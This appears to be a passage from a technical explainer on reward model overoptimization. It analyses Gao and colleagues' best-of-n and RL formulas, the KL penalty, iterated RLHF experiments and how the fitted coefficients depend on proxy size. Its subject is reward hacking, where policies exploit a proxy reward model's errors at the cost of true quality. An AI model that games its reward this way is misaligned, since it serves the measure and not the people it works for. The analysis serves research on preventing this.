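Gold reward on an individual prompt can deviate far from the smooth parabola. In the earlier riddle about something full of holes that still holds water, the proxy scored the tornado answer highest from n = 100 to n = 1,000, so gold reward stayed at −0.34 while d rose from 1.90 to 2.43. The bore hole answer scored highest at n = 3,000 and n = 10,000.

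A parabola with a positive β has a single hump, so it can't fall from 0.48 at n = 10 to −0.34 and then rise to 0.55 at n = 30,000, as this sequence does. Part of the jaggedness comes from showing one selected answer for each n. Averaging over subsets would smooth out the jumps, but the curve for a single prompt could still have several humps. At a given n, most of the weight falls on roughly the top 1/n of responses by proxy reward. Raising n moves this window up the ranking, and the mean gold reward depends on the kind of answer in it. For this riddle, the window might contain answers about sponges at one point, tornadoes further up and potholes near the top.

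Other prompts have their good and bad answers at different places in the ranking, so the humps largely cancel in the average. The average can therefore follow a parabola even if the individual prompts don't. If every prompt did follow a parabola, the average would too, with the average α and the average β, because the formula assigns the same d to a given n on every prompt.

Even then, the average curve would not peak at the average of the prompts' peaks. If two prompts have α = 1, but one has β = 0.1 and the other has β = 0.3, their curves peak at d = 5 and d = 1.67, which average 3.33. The average curve has β = 0.2 and peaks at d = 2.5. At that distance, the first prompt has gained 1.88 and is still improving, while the second has gained 0.63 and is already getting worse. An n chosen from the average curve is therefore too small for the first prompt and too large for the second.

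Variation between prompts also determines how precisely researchers know the curve. Shah and Li treat each prompt and its whole pool of responses as one independent observation when calculating error bars. A pool of 60,000 responses is enough to estimate the curve for its own prompt quite well over most of the range, but it counts as only one observation in the average over prompts.

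## The logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning

The distance d grows during reinforcement learning, so the checkpoints of a single training run give a whole curve of gold reward against d. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves with R(d) = d(α − β log d).

### Slope, peak and return to zero

Differentiating the formula gives the slope,

R′(d) = α − β − β log d.

The slope is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). At that distance, α − β log d equals β, so the peak gold reward is β times the distance. Gold reward returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), about 2.72 times the peak's distance.

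With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the curve looks like this:

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.01 | 0.37 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 | 0 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.03 | −0.20 |
| 28.0 | 786 | 0 | −0.30 |

Each doubling of d lowers the slope by the same amount, β log 2. The curve therefore bends sharply at first and more gently as d grows, whereas the parabola's slope falls at a constant rate.

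In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the gain at d = 1, because log 1 is zero, rather than the slope at the origin as in the best-of-n formula. Its value therefore depends on the unit of KL divergence. In the example, measuring KL divergence in bits instead of nats would change α from 1 to 0.88 without changing the curve.

For any α and β, the gain at c times the peak distance is c(1 − log c) times the peak gain. A run that stops at half the peak distance, which is a quarter of the KL divergence at the peak, reaches 85% of the peak gain. A run that continues to twice the peak distance ends with 61%.

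The peak's location is sensitive to the coefficients because it depends exponentially on their ratio. Lowering β from 0.30 to 0.27 moves the peak from d = 10.3 to 14.9 and raises its height from 3.1 to 4.0. Raising β to 0.33 moves the peak to 7.6 and lowers its height to 2.5. This sensitivity matters most when predicting the peak from the early part of a run. If β were 0.15, the peak would be at about 84,000 nats, which no ordinary run would reach.

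### The infinite slope at the origin

Gao and colleagues noted that their formula probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite because −β log d grows without limit as d approaches zero. For small changes to the policy, the gain is proportional to d, so the true curve must start as a straight line.

The error is small in absolute terms. Below d = 1, log d is negative, so the β term adds to the gain instead of reducing it. It adds at most β/e, at d = 1/e (about 0.37). In the example, this maximum is 0.11, while the curve peaks at 3.09. The slope also rises slowly as d approaches 0, reaching only 2.1 at d = 0.01. An error of this size hardly affects a fit to a run that covers tens or hundreds of nats. It is serious only in calculations that rely on the start of the curve, such as the prediction for repeated retraining.

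### The rejected alternatives

Gao and colleagues wanted a formula with a finite slope at the origin and tried several. The simplest, d(α − β log(1 + d)), has slope α there, but it extrapolated substantially worse than the formula they chose.

With the same coefficients, the two curves have almost the same shape at large distances and differ by roughly β, so the poor extrapolation must come from the coefficients fitted to the early data. In the invented example below, the second column is the logarithmic formula with α = 1 and β = 0.3. The third is the log(1 + d) form, with coefficients of 1.31 and 0.45 so that it matches the logarithmic formula at d = 1 and d = 4.

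| d | d(α − β log d) | d(α − β log(1 + d)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| 10 | 3.09 | 2.26 |
| 20 | 2.03 | −1.34 |

The curves differ by at most about 0.05 between d = 1 and d = 4. But log(1 + d) changes more slowly than log d at small distances, so matching the early bend requires a larger β, which makes the curve fall too soon. Gao and colleagues did not say in which direction their own extrapolations were wrong. They also considered replacing the 1 with a fitted constant, but that would have added a third coefficient.

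Another candidate was the power law d(α − βd^γ), which also has slope α at the origin and needs a third coefficient, γ. Setting γ = 1 gives the best-of-n parabola. The best fits to the reinforcement learning curves had small values of γ, which make the power law nearly the same as the logarithmic formula.

To see why, write γ as 1/m, with m large. Since x^(1/m) = exp(log x / m), expanding the exponential gives

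m(x^(1/m) − 1) = log x + (log x)²/(2m) + …,

which approaches log x as m grows. For x = 10, the left side is 2.59 at m = 10 and 2.33 at m = 100, and log 10 is 2.30. Now give the power law the coefficients α + mβ and mβ:

d(α + mβ − mβd^(1/m)) = d(α − β × m(d^(1/m) − 1)) → d(α − β log d).

The power law's finite slope at the origin is not much of an advantage here. The slope is α + mβ, which for α = 1 and β = 0.3 is 4 when γ = 0.1 and 31 when γ = 0.01. The two large coefficients also nearly cancel, which makes them hard to estimate separately. The logarithmic formula describes almost the same curve with one fewer coefficient.

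Gao and colleagues tested the logarithmic formula by fitting it to the lower-KL part of each run and comparing the extrapolated curve with the rest of the run. However, they had chosen the formula by experimenting with all their curves, so this test is weaker evidence than the prediction they made in advance for best-of-n.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

In separate runs, Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, λ, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Gold reward plotted against KL divergence followed the same curve for every λ. A stronger penalty only made the KL divergence level off sooner, so the run ended at an earlier point on the curve.

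They concluded that the penalty affected gold reward in the same way as early stopping. In terms of the formula, λ determines how large d gets and leaves α and β unchanged. With the example values, a penalty that held the policy at d = 5 would give a gain of 2.6, the same as an unpenalized run stopped at d = 5.

At a given KL divergence, penalized policies had higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones but no measurable advantage in gold reward, so the gap between the two rewards was larger. For this reason, Gao and colleagues turned the penalty off in their other experiments. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the higher proxy reward means the penalized policies differ from the unpenalized ones. The penalty is equivalent to early stopping only in average gold reward, and the responses could differ in other ways.

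The result also matters when training stops at a target proxy reward, because a penalized run reaches the target at a smaller KL divergence than an unpenalized run. The penalized run therefore has less gold reward if both runs stop before the gold reward peaks, and more if both stop after the peak.

Gao and colleagues warned of evidence that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. They had mostly used PPO's default settings. They also did not know why the indirect restraint from PPO's clipping seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

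Contrary to their finding, Lambert writes in his textbook that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though training may need more steps to reach that distance. Experiments since 2022 have had mixed results, and few of them compare penalties at equal KL divergence.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model setup with openly available models and mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a penalty of 0.2, which significantly reduced the final gold reward. When they combined five reward models conservatively, a penalty of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss. The single-model result is what we would expect if the penalty acted as early stopping and halted the policy well before its gold reward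 peaked. The ensemble is a different proxy, so it would have its own gold-reward curve.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compares the KL penalty with actual early stopping on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. It uses a detector of reward hacking (high scores gained by exploiting the reward model's errors) to decide when to stop training. Early stopping achieved a higher win rate than the KL penalty, with GPT-4 as the judge. The two methods can therefore give different results in practice, but a badly chosen λ could also explain the difference, because it would stop the policy at the wrong point on the same curve.

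Other kinds of regularization do change the relation between KL divergence and gold reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tests a method that keeps the policy to responses like those in the reward model's training data, whether or not they are close to the initial policy. This method avoided overoptimization at larger KL divergences, whereas with the ordinary KL penalty, at several strengths, gold reward rose only near the initial policy. A logarithmic curve fitted to ordinary PPO therefore may not describe a policy trained with another regularizer.

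The clearest conflict comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), whose experiments divide training into stages and make the current policy the new reference for the penalty after each one. The policy that maximizes reward r minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference is the reference reweighted by exp(r/λ) (exponential tilting). If every stage reaches its optimum, the policy after i stages is the original reference reweighted by exp(ir/λ), which is also the optimum for the original reference with the penalty lowered to λ/i.

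If only the end point mattered, lowering the penalty during training and resetting the reference would perform equally well once they had converged. The falling penalty did notably better than a fixed one, but resetting the reference did better still. Taking more training steps between resets also improved the trade-off between KL divergence and gold reward, which is hard to explain if gold reward depends on KL divergence alone. However, the reference moves in this comparison, so it doesn't directly repeat the 2022 experiment with fixed penalties.

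### Retraining the reward model k times

Another way to limit overoptimization is to replace the proxy before the policy has moved too far from the responses that trained it. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model, and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose k rounds cover a total distance d in equal steps of d/k. Each round adds

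(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)),

and k such rounds add up to

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining adds βd log k to the predicted gold reward, compared with a single round over the same distance. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that d is additive, so k rounds of length d/k take the policy a distance d from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on how KL divergence grew in their runs. They expected the result to hold only up to some maximum k, because the formula must fail below some minimum distance.

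The table shows the predicted gain at a total distance of d = 10.3, again with α = 1 and β = 0.3. The last column uses the rejected log(1 + d) form with the same coefficients. A straight line with slope α would give 10.31.

| Rounds, k | Distance per round | Logarithmic formula | log(1 + d) form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 3.09 | 2.81 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 7.38 | 6.37 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 10.22 | 8.12 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 17.34 | 10.01 |
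| 1,000 | 0.01 | 24.46 | 10.28 |

The benefit comes entirely from repeating the steep start of the curve and avoiding the part where it bends. With four rounds, both forms predict a similarly large benefit. With more than about ten, each round covers a distance below 1, where the β term of the logarithmic formula wrongly adds to the gain. The predicted total then exceeds αd and keeps rising with log k. Under the log(1 + d) form, the total is d(α − β log(1 + d/k)), which stays below αd for any k.

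For any formula R, the total gain from k rounds of R(d/k) approaches d times the slope of R at the origin as k increases. The benefit of retraining is therefore limited unless that slope is infinite, as it is for the log d formula. The data that favoured log d over log(1 + d) came mostly from much larger distances, so they give little support to the prediction of unlimited gains.

The assumptions are demanding even for a few rounds. For α and β to stay constant, each new reward model must be as accurate around the latest policy as the first was around the initial policy, and there must be as much room for improvement as before. If every round ran to its peak, four rounds would reach d = 41 with a gain of 12.4, more than twelve standard deviations of gold reward. The final policy may also be closer to the initial one than the sum of the rounds' distances, because training against a reward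 model that corrects its predecessor's mistakes may undo some of the earlier changes.

### Experiments with repeated retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, proxies of 70 and 160 million, and a policy of 410 million. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and PPO ran for 6,000 steps against the new proxy. They measured gold reward every 300 steps on 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

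They varied the starting policy for each round. One option was to continue from the previous round's policy, which is the closest to the calculation by Gao and colleagues. Another was to return to the initial policy every time, so that distance did not accumulate across rounds and only the reward model carried over from earlier ones.

In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats (d = 14) and became negative. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds together gave the best results. Most of the improvement had come by the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth.

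Part of this improvement came from having more data, because the pooled training set in round four had four times as many comparisons as in round one. But when Wolf and colleagues kept the training set the same size, either by using only the newest comparisons or by sampling from every round, gold reward still improved substantially over round one. The source of the comparisons therefore mattered as well as their number. In both cases, the curve of gold reward against KL divergence changed from round to round, even though the policy always started from the same place. This contradicts the assumption that α and β are constant, and the benefit was larger than that assumption predicts.

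When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Its mean gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attributed this to falling entropy, meaning that after so much optimization the policy's outputs varied too little for it to improve. They got better results by starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights. Gold reward then improved steadily on average, though it didn't catch up with the runs that went back to the initial policy.

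This failure is not a clean test of βd log k. The prediction divides a fixed distance into shorter rounds, but Wolf and colleagues ran every round for the same number of steps, which was enough to overoptimize. The formula predicts losses for rounds that long. In the example, a round that goes beyond d = 28 lowers gold reward, and repeating it multiplies the loss. However, with constant coefficients, each new round would still begin with a rise like the first one, and the later rounds did not recover in that way. Wolf and colleagues did not fit α and β, so their experiment gives no estimate of the extra gain to compare with βd log k.

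Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, identified a reason more frequent retraining can fail. The policy determines which responses enter the reward model's next training set. If it concentrates on responses that the reward model overrates, retraining on them can reinforce the error. They proposed correcting the policy's objective to account for how its responses will change the reward model.

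The first experiment used a toy problem with ten continuous variables, a known true utility and a small neural network as the reward model. It alternated 4,000 times between briefly optimizing the policy and updating the reward model on only the 50 most recent samples. This resembles the case of very large k, where the logarithmic formula predicts the largest gain. The uncorrected policy moved toward the optimum and then drifted away, while the corrected one reached it. This drift was more likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true utility, and a larger reward model could substantially improve the uncorrected method.

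Gauthier and colleagues also ran 500 iterations with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. At each iteration, the policy wrote eight responses and trained on the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. Another language model compared the resulting policies on 817 questions. Excluding ties, the corrected policy won 63% of the comparisons when the correction used the simulated labeller's true preferences, and 55% when it estimated the reward model's errors from successive versions of the model. These win rates suggest that ordinary retraining left avoidable errors in place, but they don't show that retraining did harm, because the experiment did not compare repeated retraining with a single round. The formula has no term for errors that depend on what the policy did in earlier rounds.

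## How the coefficients were estimated and what they depend on

The values of α and β depend on the scale of the gold reward as well as the quality of the proxy, so they mean little until researchers fix that scale.

### Setting the scale

Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, which is why neither formula has a constant term.

They also scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one, so α and β are in standard deviations of gold reward. They later decided this step was unnecessary but kept it.

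A third step, recalibration, applies only to the proxies. The gold model's deterministic labels don't distinguish a lead of 0.1 points from a lead of 3 points, although the Bradley–Terry model would give preference probabilities of 52% and 95%. A proxy trained on such labels becomes overconfident, and its scores spread too far apart. The researchers corrected this with a validation set of soft labels, which record the gold model's confidence as a probability p instead of a yes or no. They multiplied each proxy's scores by the factor c that minimized the average of

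−[p log σ(cΔ) + (1 − p) log σ(−cΔ)],

where Δ is the difference between the proxy's scores for the two responses. If the proxy puts one response 2 points ahead, it predicts an 88% preference. If the gold model's probability is only 62%, the best c for that pair is about 0.25. One value of c has to serve all pairs, so it corrects the proxy's general overconfidence and leaves its ranking of responses unchanged.

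Recalibration stretches or shrinks the proxy-reward curve, which makes the gap between proxy and gold reward meaningful, but it doesn't change α and β for gold reward. Gao and colleagues made all these adjustments after the experiments. Rescaling a proxy has no effect on best-of-n, which uses only the ranking. They thought it probably had no effect on reinforcement learning either, because Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights, is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss.

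The paper does not specify which responses the unit variance refers to, and the choice affects the coefficients. Suppose gold reward has a variance of 1 among responses to the same prompt, and the prompts' averages have a variance of 3. The variance over all responses is then 4. Dividing rewards by the overall standard deviation of 2 gives coefficients half as large as dividing them by the within-prompt standard deviation of 1.

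Some later studies describe their normalization more explicitly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes sampling 10 responses from the initial policy for each of 500 prompts and normalizing each reward model by the mean and standard deviation of all 5,000 scores. Aouad and colleagues measured each gain from the prompt's own average and divided it by a fixed standard deviation of gold reward. Subtracting each prompt's mean gives the same average curve as subtracting the mean over all prompts, but the choice of divisor changes the curve's scale.

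Values of α and β aren't directly comparable between studies that scaled gold reward differently. The ratio α/β is safer to compare because the scale cancels out. But even the ratio is of little help when a study fits the formula to something other than gold reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the logarithmic formula to a policy's win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge. Win rate can't exceed 100%, so equal gains in reward needn't produce equal gains in win rate, and no constant factor converts one set of coefficients into the other.

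### Proxy size

In the main sweep, Gao and colleagues varied only the size of the proxy, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for all sizes, and only β needed to vary. In both cases, β fell as the proxy grew, which weakened the term that bends the curve down.

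Sharing α makes the trend in β cleaner, because errors in the two coefficients tend to offset each other. For example, the logarithmic curve with α = 1.05 and β = 0.325 stays within 0.08 of the curve with α = 1 and β = 0.3 from d = 0 to d = 10, where the gain is about 3. Noise in the data could easily shift a fit from one pair to the other. Sharing α prevents this, but any small real change in α with proxy size then appears as a change in β.

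β rises as the proxy shrinks from 3 billion to 3 million parameters, but it would have to start falling at some smaller size. A proxy that ranked responses at random would leave mean gold reward unchanged for every n, so both best-of-n coefficients would be zero. Near-chance accuracy was therefore a good reason to exclude the two smallest models, although the researchers also knew that those models were off the trend.

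In the 2023 version of the paper, Gao and colleagues added that their setup gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably worsens as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model. The largest proxy was half that size. Part of the fall in β as proxies grow may therefore reflect their increasing similarity to this particular gold model. If so, β would fall more slowly when measured against human judgement.

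*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) also found a roughly logarithmic benefit from larger proxies, though in different units. The study used language models as judges that compare two stories and name the better one. The gold standard was a judge with 32 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6 to 14 billion. For proxies that gave only a verdict, each doubling in size was associated with a gain of about 136 Elo points in the policy's gold rating, averaged over the five best checkpoints. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 136 points means winning about 69% of comparisons. The figure comes from a fit to 16 configurations, and the paper presents it as a description of those runs, not a prediction for larger models. The fit describes how high the gold rating got in training and has no separate terms for the rise and the downturn, so the figure can't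 be converted into α and β.

### What a constant α means

The consequences of a shared α follow from algebra on the formula and are not findings of the paper. Since α is the gain at d = 1, a shared α makes all fitted reinforcement learning curves pass through the same point at 1 nat. The table shows four curves with an invented α of 1.

| β | Gain at d = 0.5 | Gain at d = 1 | Gain at d = 3 | Peak distance | Peak gain |
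|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.68 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 0.35 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.85 | 6.4 | 2.24 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 2.01 | 10.3 | 3.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 2.18 | 20.1 | 5.02 |

Beyond 1 nat, a smaller β gives more gold reward, as we would expect of a better proxy. Below 1 nat, the order reverses, and the worst proxy gives slightly more gold reward than the others. There is no obvious reason for a weak proxy to do better at the start, and the formula is least reliable in this region. The curves also have few points there. If d grows in proportion to training steps, only about the first tenth of a run to 100 nats lies below 1 nat.

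The constancy of α also depends on the unit of KL divergence. If a change of unit multiplies every d by c, the same curve has new coefficients:

α′ = (α + β log c)/c and β′ = β/c.

Changing the unit of KL divergence gives a new α that depends on β, so it varies between proxies even though the old α didn't. Switching from nats to bits multiplies d by 1.20, and α then falls between 0.87 and 0.89 for the four curves in the table, a spread small enough for noise to hide. A unit of 100 nats multiplies d by 0.1, and α then ranges from 0.79 for the worst proxy to 4.24 for the best. The curves are the same in every unit, but α is the gain at a KL divergence of one unit, and at 100 nats the gains differ widely.

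A constant α means that the curves cross near 1 nat. If they crossed at some other distance d₀, then α + β log(1/d₀) would be the same for every proxy, and α itself would vary between proxies. In practice, the result means that proxies of very different sizes give similar gold reward early in training and differ mainly later. It doesn't identify a component of gold reward that is independent of the proxy, which matters when interpreting α and β as two kinds of Goodhart effect.

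The best-of-n formula has no such complication. There, α′ = α/c and β′ = β/c², so the coefficients never mix.

### Predicting the peak for a new proxy size

A researcher who knows how both coefficients change with proxy size can predict a proxy's gold-reward curve before training it. The researcher fits α and β at several sizes, reads both coefficients off their trend lines at the new size, and puts them into the formula for the peak. In the invented example below, α rises by 0.10 and β falls by 0.03 with each tenfold increase in size. The row for 300 million parameters is the prediction.

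| Proxy parameters | α | β | Peak distance, α/(2β) | Peak gain, α²/(4β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.80 | 0.200 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 100 million | 0.90 | 0.170 | 2.6 | 1.19 |
| 300 million (predicted) | 0.95 | 0.156 | 3.0 | 1.44 |
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 0.140 | 3.6 | 1.79 |

An error of 0.01 in the predicted β would change the peak gain to about 1.36 or 1.54. For reinforcement learning, a researcher would need to predict only β, since α is shared. However, the peak gain, β exp(α/β − 1), is more sensitive to β. In the earlier table, equal decreases in β raise the peak gain by 0.45, then 0.85, then 1.93.

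Predictions far beyond the measured sizes are unreliable, because a coefficient that falls with the logarithm of size must eventually reach zero. In the example, this happens at about 46 trillion parameters. The predicted peak is already implausible at one trillion parameters, where it is a gain of 8.5 standard deviations at d = 13, or 169 nats, a distance that no practical number of samples could reach.

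Gao and colleagues said their trends can predict, for example, the peak gold scores for different proxy sizes. They did not describe a test in which they fitted the trends without one size and compared the predicted curve for that size with the measured one. For best-of-n, they predicted in advance how the curves would extend to larger n, but this didn't test the trends across proxy sizes.

### Data size and policy size

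Gao and colleagues also found that training a 12-million-parameter proxy on more comparisons gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, they tested every combination of proxy size and data size. The trends in α and β were less clean for data size than for proxy size, so there was no comparable way to predict a curve from the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues later proposed a law for the height of the peak instead.

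Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not need much less data to reach the threshold. This surprised the researchers because it contradicted some of their internal results, and they thought it might be an artefact of this setup.

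Small datasets also mean fewer training steps, so the researchers checked whether the proxies had trained for too few steps. A proxy that predicts 50% for every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Averaged over proxy sizes, one pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686. Four passes through the same data gave 0.684, with no change in gold reward. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons took as many steps as those four passes but gave a loss of 0.655 and substantially higher gold reward. The proxies therefore needed new comparisons rather than more passes through the same ones.

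The researchers also suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, even if they differed in size and amount of training data. They compared validation loss with gold reward at n = 1,000 and found only weak evidence for this.

The policy-size experiments compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, using both the 12-million-parameter proxy and a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started with higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. The researchers had thought it might overoptimize much sooner, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. If the larger policy gained 20% less and peaked at exactly the same distance, both its coefficients in the formula would be 20% smaller.

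Gao and colleagues acknowledged that two sizes might be too few to reveal a trend. Even so, Wolf and colleagues later cited the result as part of their reason for using a single small policy.

Raychev and colleagues found that gold ratings peaked earlier for larger policies when a 4-billion-parameter judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and trained for about 460 steps. The two smallest peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, and the largest at around step 130. This doesn't directly contradict the 2022 result, because a policy that peaks after fewer steps may have moved farther per step and peaked at the same KL divergence. The two studies also used different training algorithms. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger policies reached higher gold ratings.

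### What the paper leaves out about the fits

Gao and colleagues list the main settings for training the reward models and for PPO, including learning rates, batch sizes and the clipping range. For their extrapolation tests, they mark the part of each curve used to fit the coefficients. They don't state what loss the curve fits minimized, how they weighted the points, or how they chose the shared α for reinforcement learning, and they plot the coefficients without standard errors. They averaged most points in the comparison of validation loss with gold reward over several random seeds, but they don't give the number of seeds for the main curves.

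The weighting could affect the coefficients fitted for best-of-n. If a fit used every n from 1 to 1,000 and weighted them equally, half the points would have n above 500 and cover only the last 6% of the range of d, so the end of the curve would dominate the fit. Spacing the points evenly in d would give the early rise much more influence. The two choices would give the same α and β only if the data followed the parabola exactly.

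Seeds matter more for reinforcement learning, where each curve comes from a training run whose outcome can vary with the seed. Wolf and colleagues grouped the checkpoints from all their seeds by KL divergence and plotted the mean and standard deviation of gold reward in each group. The 2022 paper has no comparable measure of variation for its reinforcement learning coefficients, so readers can't tell how much α could vary with proxy size before a shared value stopped fitting the data.

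## Fit quality and later refits

The missing error bars also make it hard to judge how well the formulas fit. As evidence, Gao and colleagues plotted the fitted curves over the measured gold rewards, and the two agree well by eye. They also offered extrapolations from low to higher KL divergence and, for best-of-n, an advance prediction up to n = 60,000.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives no R², root-mean-square error or other goodness-of-fit statistic for gold reward, so readers must judge the fit from the plots. A poor fit can be hard to see in a plot, as it was when the researchers fitted a straight line to proxy reward.

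Gao and colleagues chose both formulas using the plotted curves, so a close match to those curves is also partly a result of that choice. Only the advance prediction avoids this problem.

The reinforcement learning fits are more convincing because they share α. Sharing it across the eight proxies reduces the number of coefficients from sixteen to nine, which makes it harder for a wrong formula to match all eight curves. However, Gao and colleagues learned from the fits themselves that α could be shared, so this isn't an independent test.

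The claim that the two methods need different formulas has better support for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. The power law rejected for reinforcement learning becomes the best-of-n parabola when γ = 1, and its best fits had much smaller values of γ, which is some evidence that the parabola fits reinforcement learning data poorly. Gao and colleagues described no attempt to fit the logarithmic formula to best-of-n data.

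### The two shapes on a common scale

To compare the shapes, let x be d divided by its value at the peak, and divide the gain by the peak gain. For the parabola, substituting d = xα/(2β) gives

R = [α²/(4β)] × x(2 − x).

For the logarithmic formula, substituting d = x exp(α/β − 1) turns α − β log d into β(1 − log x), so the gain is the peak gain times x(1 − log x). Neither scaled shape contains α or β, which only set the location and height of the peak in each formula.

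| x | Parabola, x(2 − x) | Logarithmic, x(1 − log x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.61 |

The parabola is symmetric about its peak and reaches half its peak gain at x = 0.29 and x = 1.71. The logarithmic curve rises faster and falls more slowly, reaching half its peak gain at x = 0.19 and x = 2.16.

These gaps are harder to detect than they look, because the table uses the true location of the peak. A researcher has to estimate that location, and a fit can hide much of the difference by shifting the peak. Suppose gold reward follows the logarithmic shape exactly, and a researcher fits a parabola by least squares to noiseless points, evenly spaced in d from the origin. The result depends on where the data end. All gains below are fractions of the true peak gain.

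| Data end at x | Root-mean-square error of the fit | Peak of the fitted parabola | Its prediction at x = 2 (true value 0.61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | −6.8 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.78 | −1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.98 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.13 | 0.45 |

When fitted to data up to the peak, the wrong formula is off by only about 5% of the peak gain and accounts for 97% of the variation in the data (R² = 0.97). It also gets the height of the peak almost exactly right. But it puts the peak too early and predicts a severe loss at x = 2, where the true curve still has 61% of its peak gain.

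So even if Gao and colleagues had reported a high R², it would not have ruled out similar formulas. Aouad and colleagues had the same problem when they fitted peak gold reward against a different variable, the number of comparisons. Two similar formulas had R² values of 0.992 and 0.990.

The most useful measurements are well past the peak, at x between 1.5 and 2, with enough repeated runs to estimate the noise. For best-of-n, reaching this range requires a weak proxy. If gold reward peaks at n = 10, then x = 2 corresponds to an n of about 740, which takes little compute. With the earlier example's peak at n = 1,400, x = 2 would take too many samples to be practical. For reinforcement learning, x = 2 means four times the KL divergence at the peak, so a run that peaks at 10 nats would have to continue to 40.

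Measurements at small x are less decisive. The curves differ by 0.16 at x = 0.25, but the logarithmic formula is known to be wrong near the origin, so a misfit there wouldn't show that it is wrong at larger x. The best test would be to fit both formulas to the same points, for both methods, then compare their errors on points at larger x that neither fit used.

### A refit without a reward model

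Rafael Rafailov and colleagues did fit rival formulas to the same data, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. These algorithms train a policy on comparisons without first training a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from exponential tilting, which makes the best policy under a KL penalty the initial policy reweighted by exp(r/λ). Solving for the reward gives

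r(x, y) = λ log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only differences between two responses to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. This leaves a loss that contains only the policy:

−log σ(z), where z = λ log [π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − λ log [π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)].

The policy acts as its own reward model. The researchers also tested the variants IPO and SLiC, which replace −log σ(z) with (z − 1)² and max(0, 1 − z), respectively.

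They trained Pythia models, a family of openly available language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each run made one pass through 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They trained with seven values of λ for each algorithm and model size, for 63 runs in total. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, and they used the win rate in place of gold reward.

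Each of Gao and colleagues' 2022 curves follows a single unpenalized run through training, whereas each curve here joins the end points of runs with different penalties. A second set of fits added four intermediate checkpoints from each run. Win rate rose and then fell with KL divergence for all three algorithms. The runs with weak penalties did best after about a quarter of the data and then got worse as their KL divergence grew.

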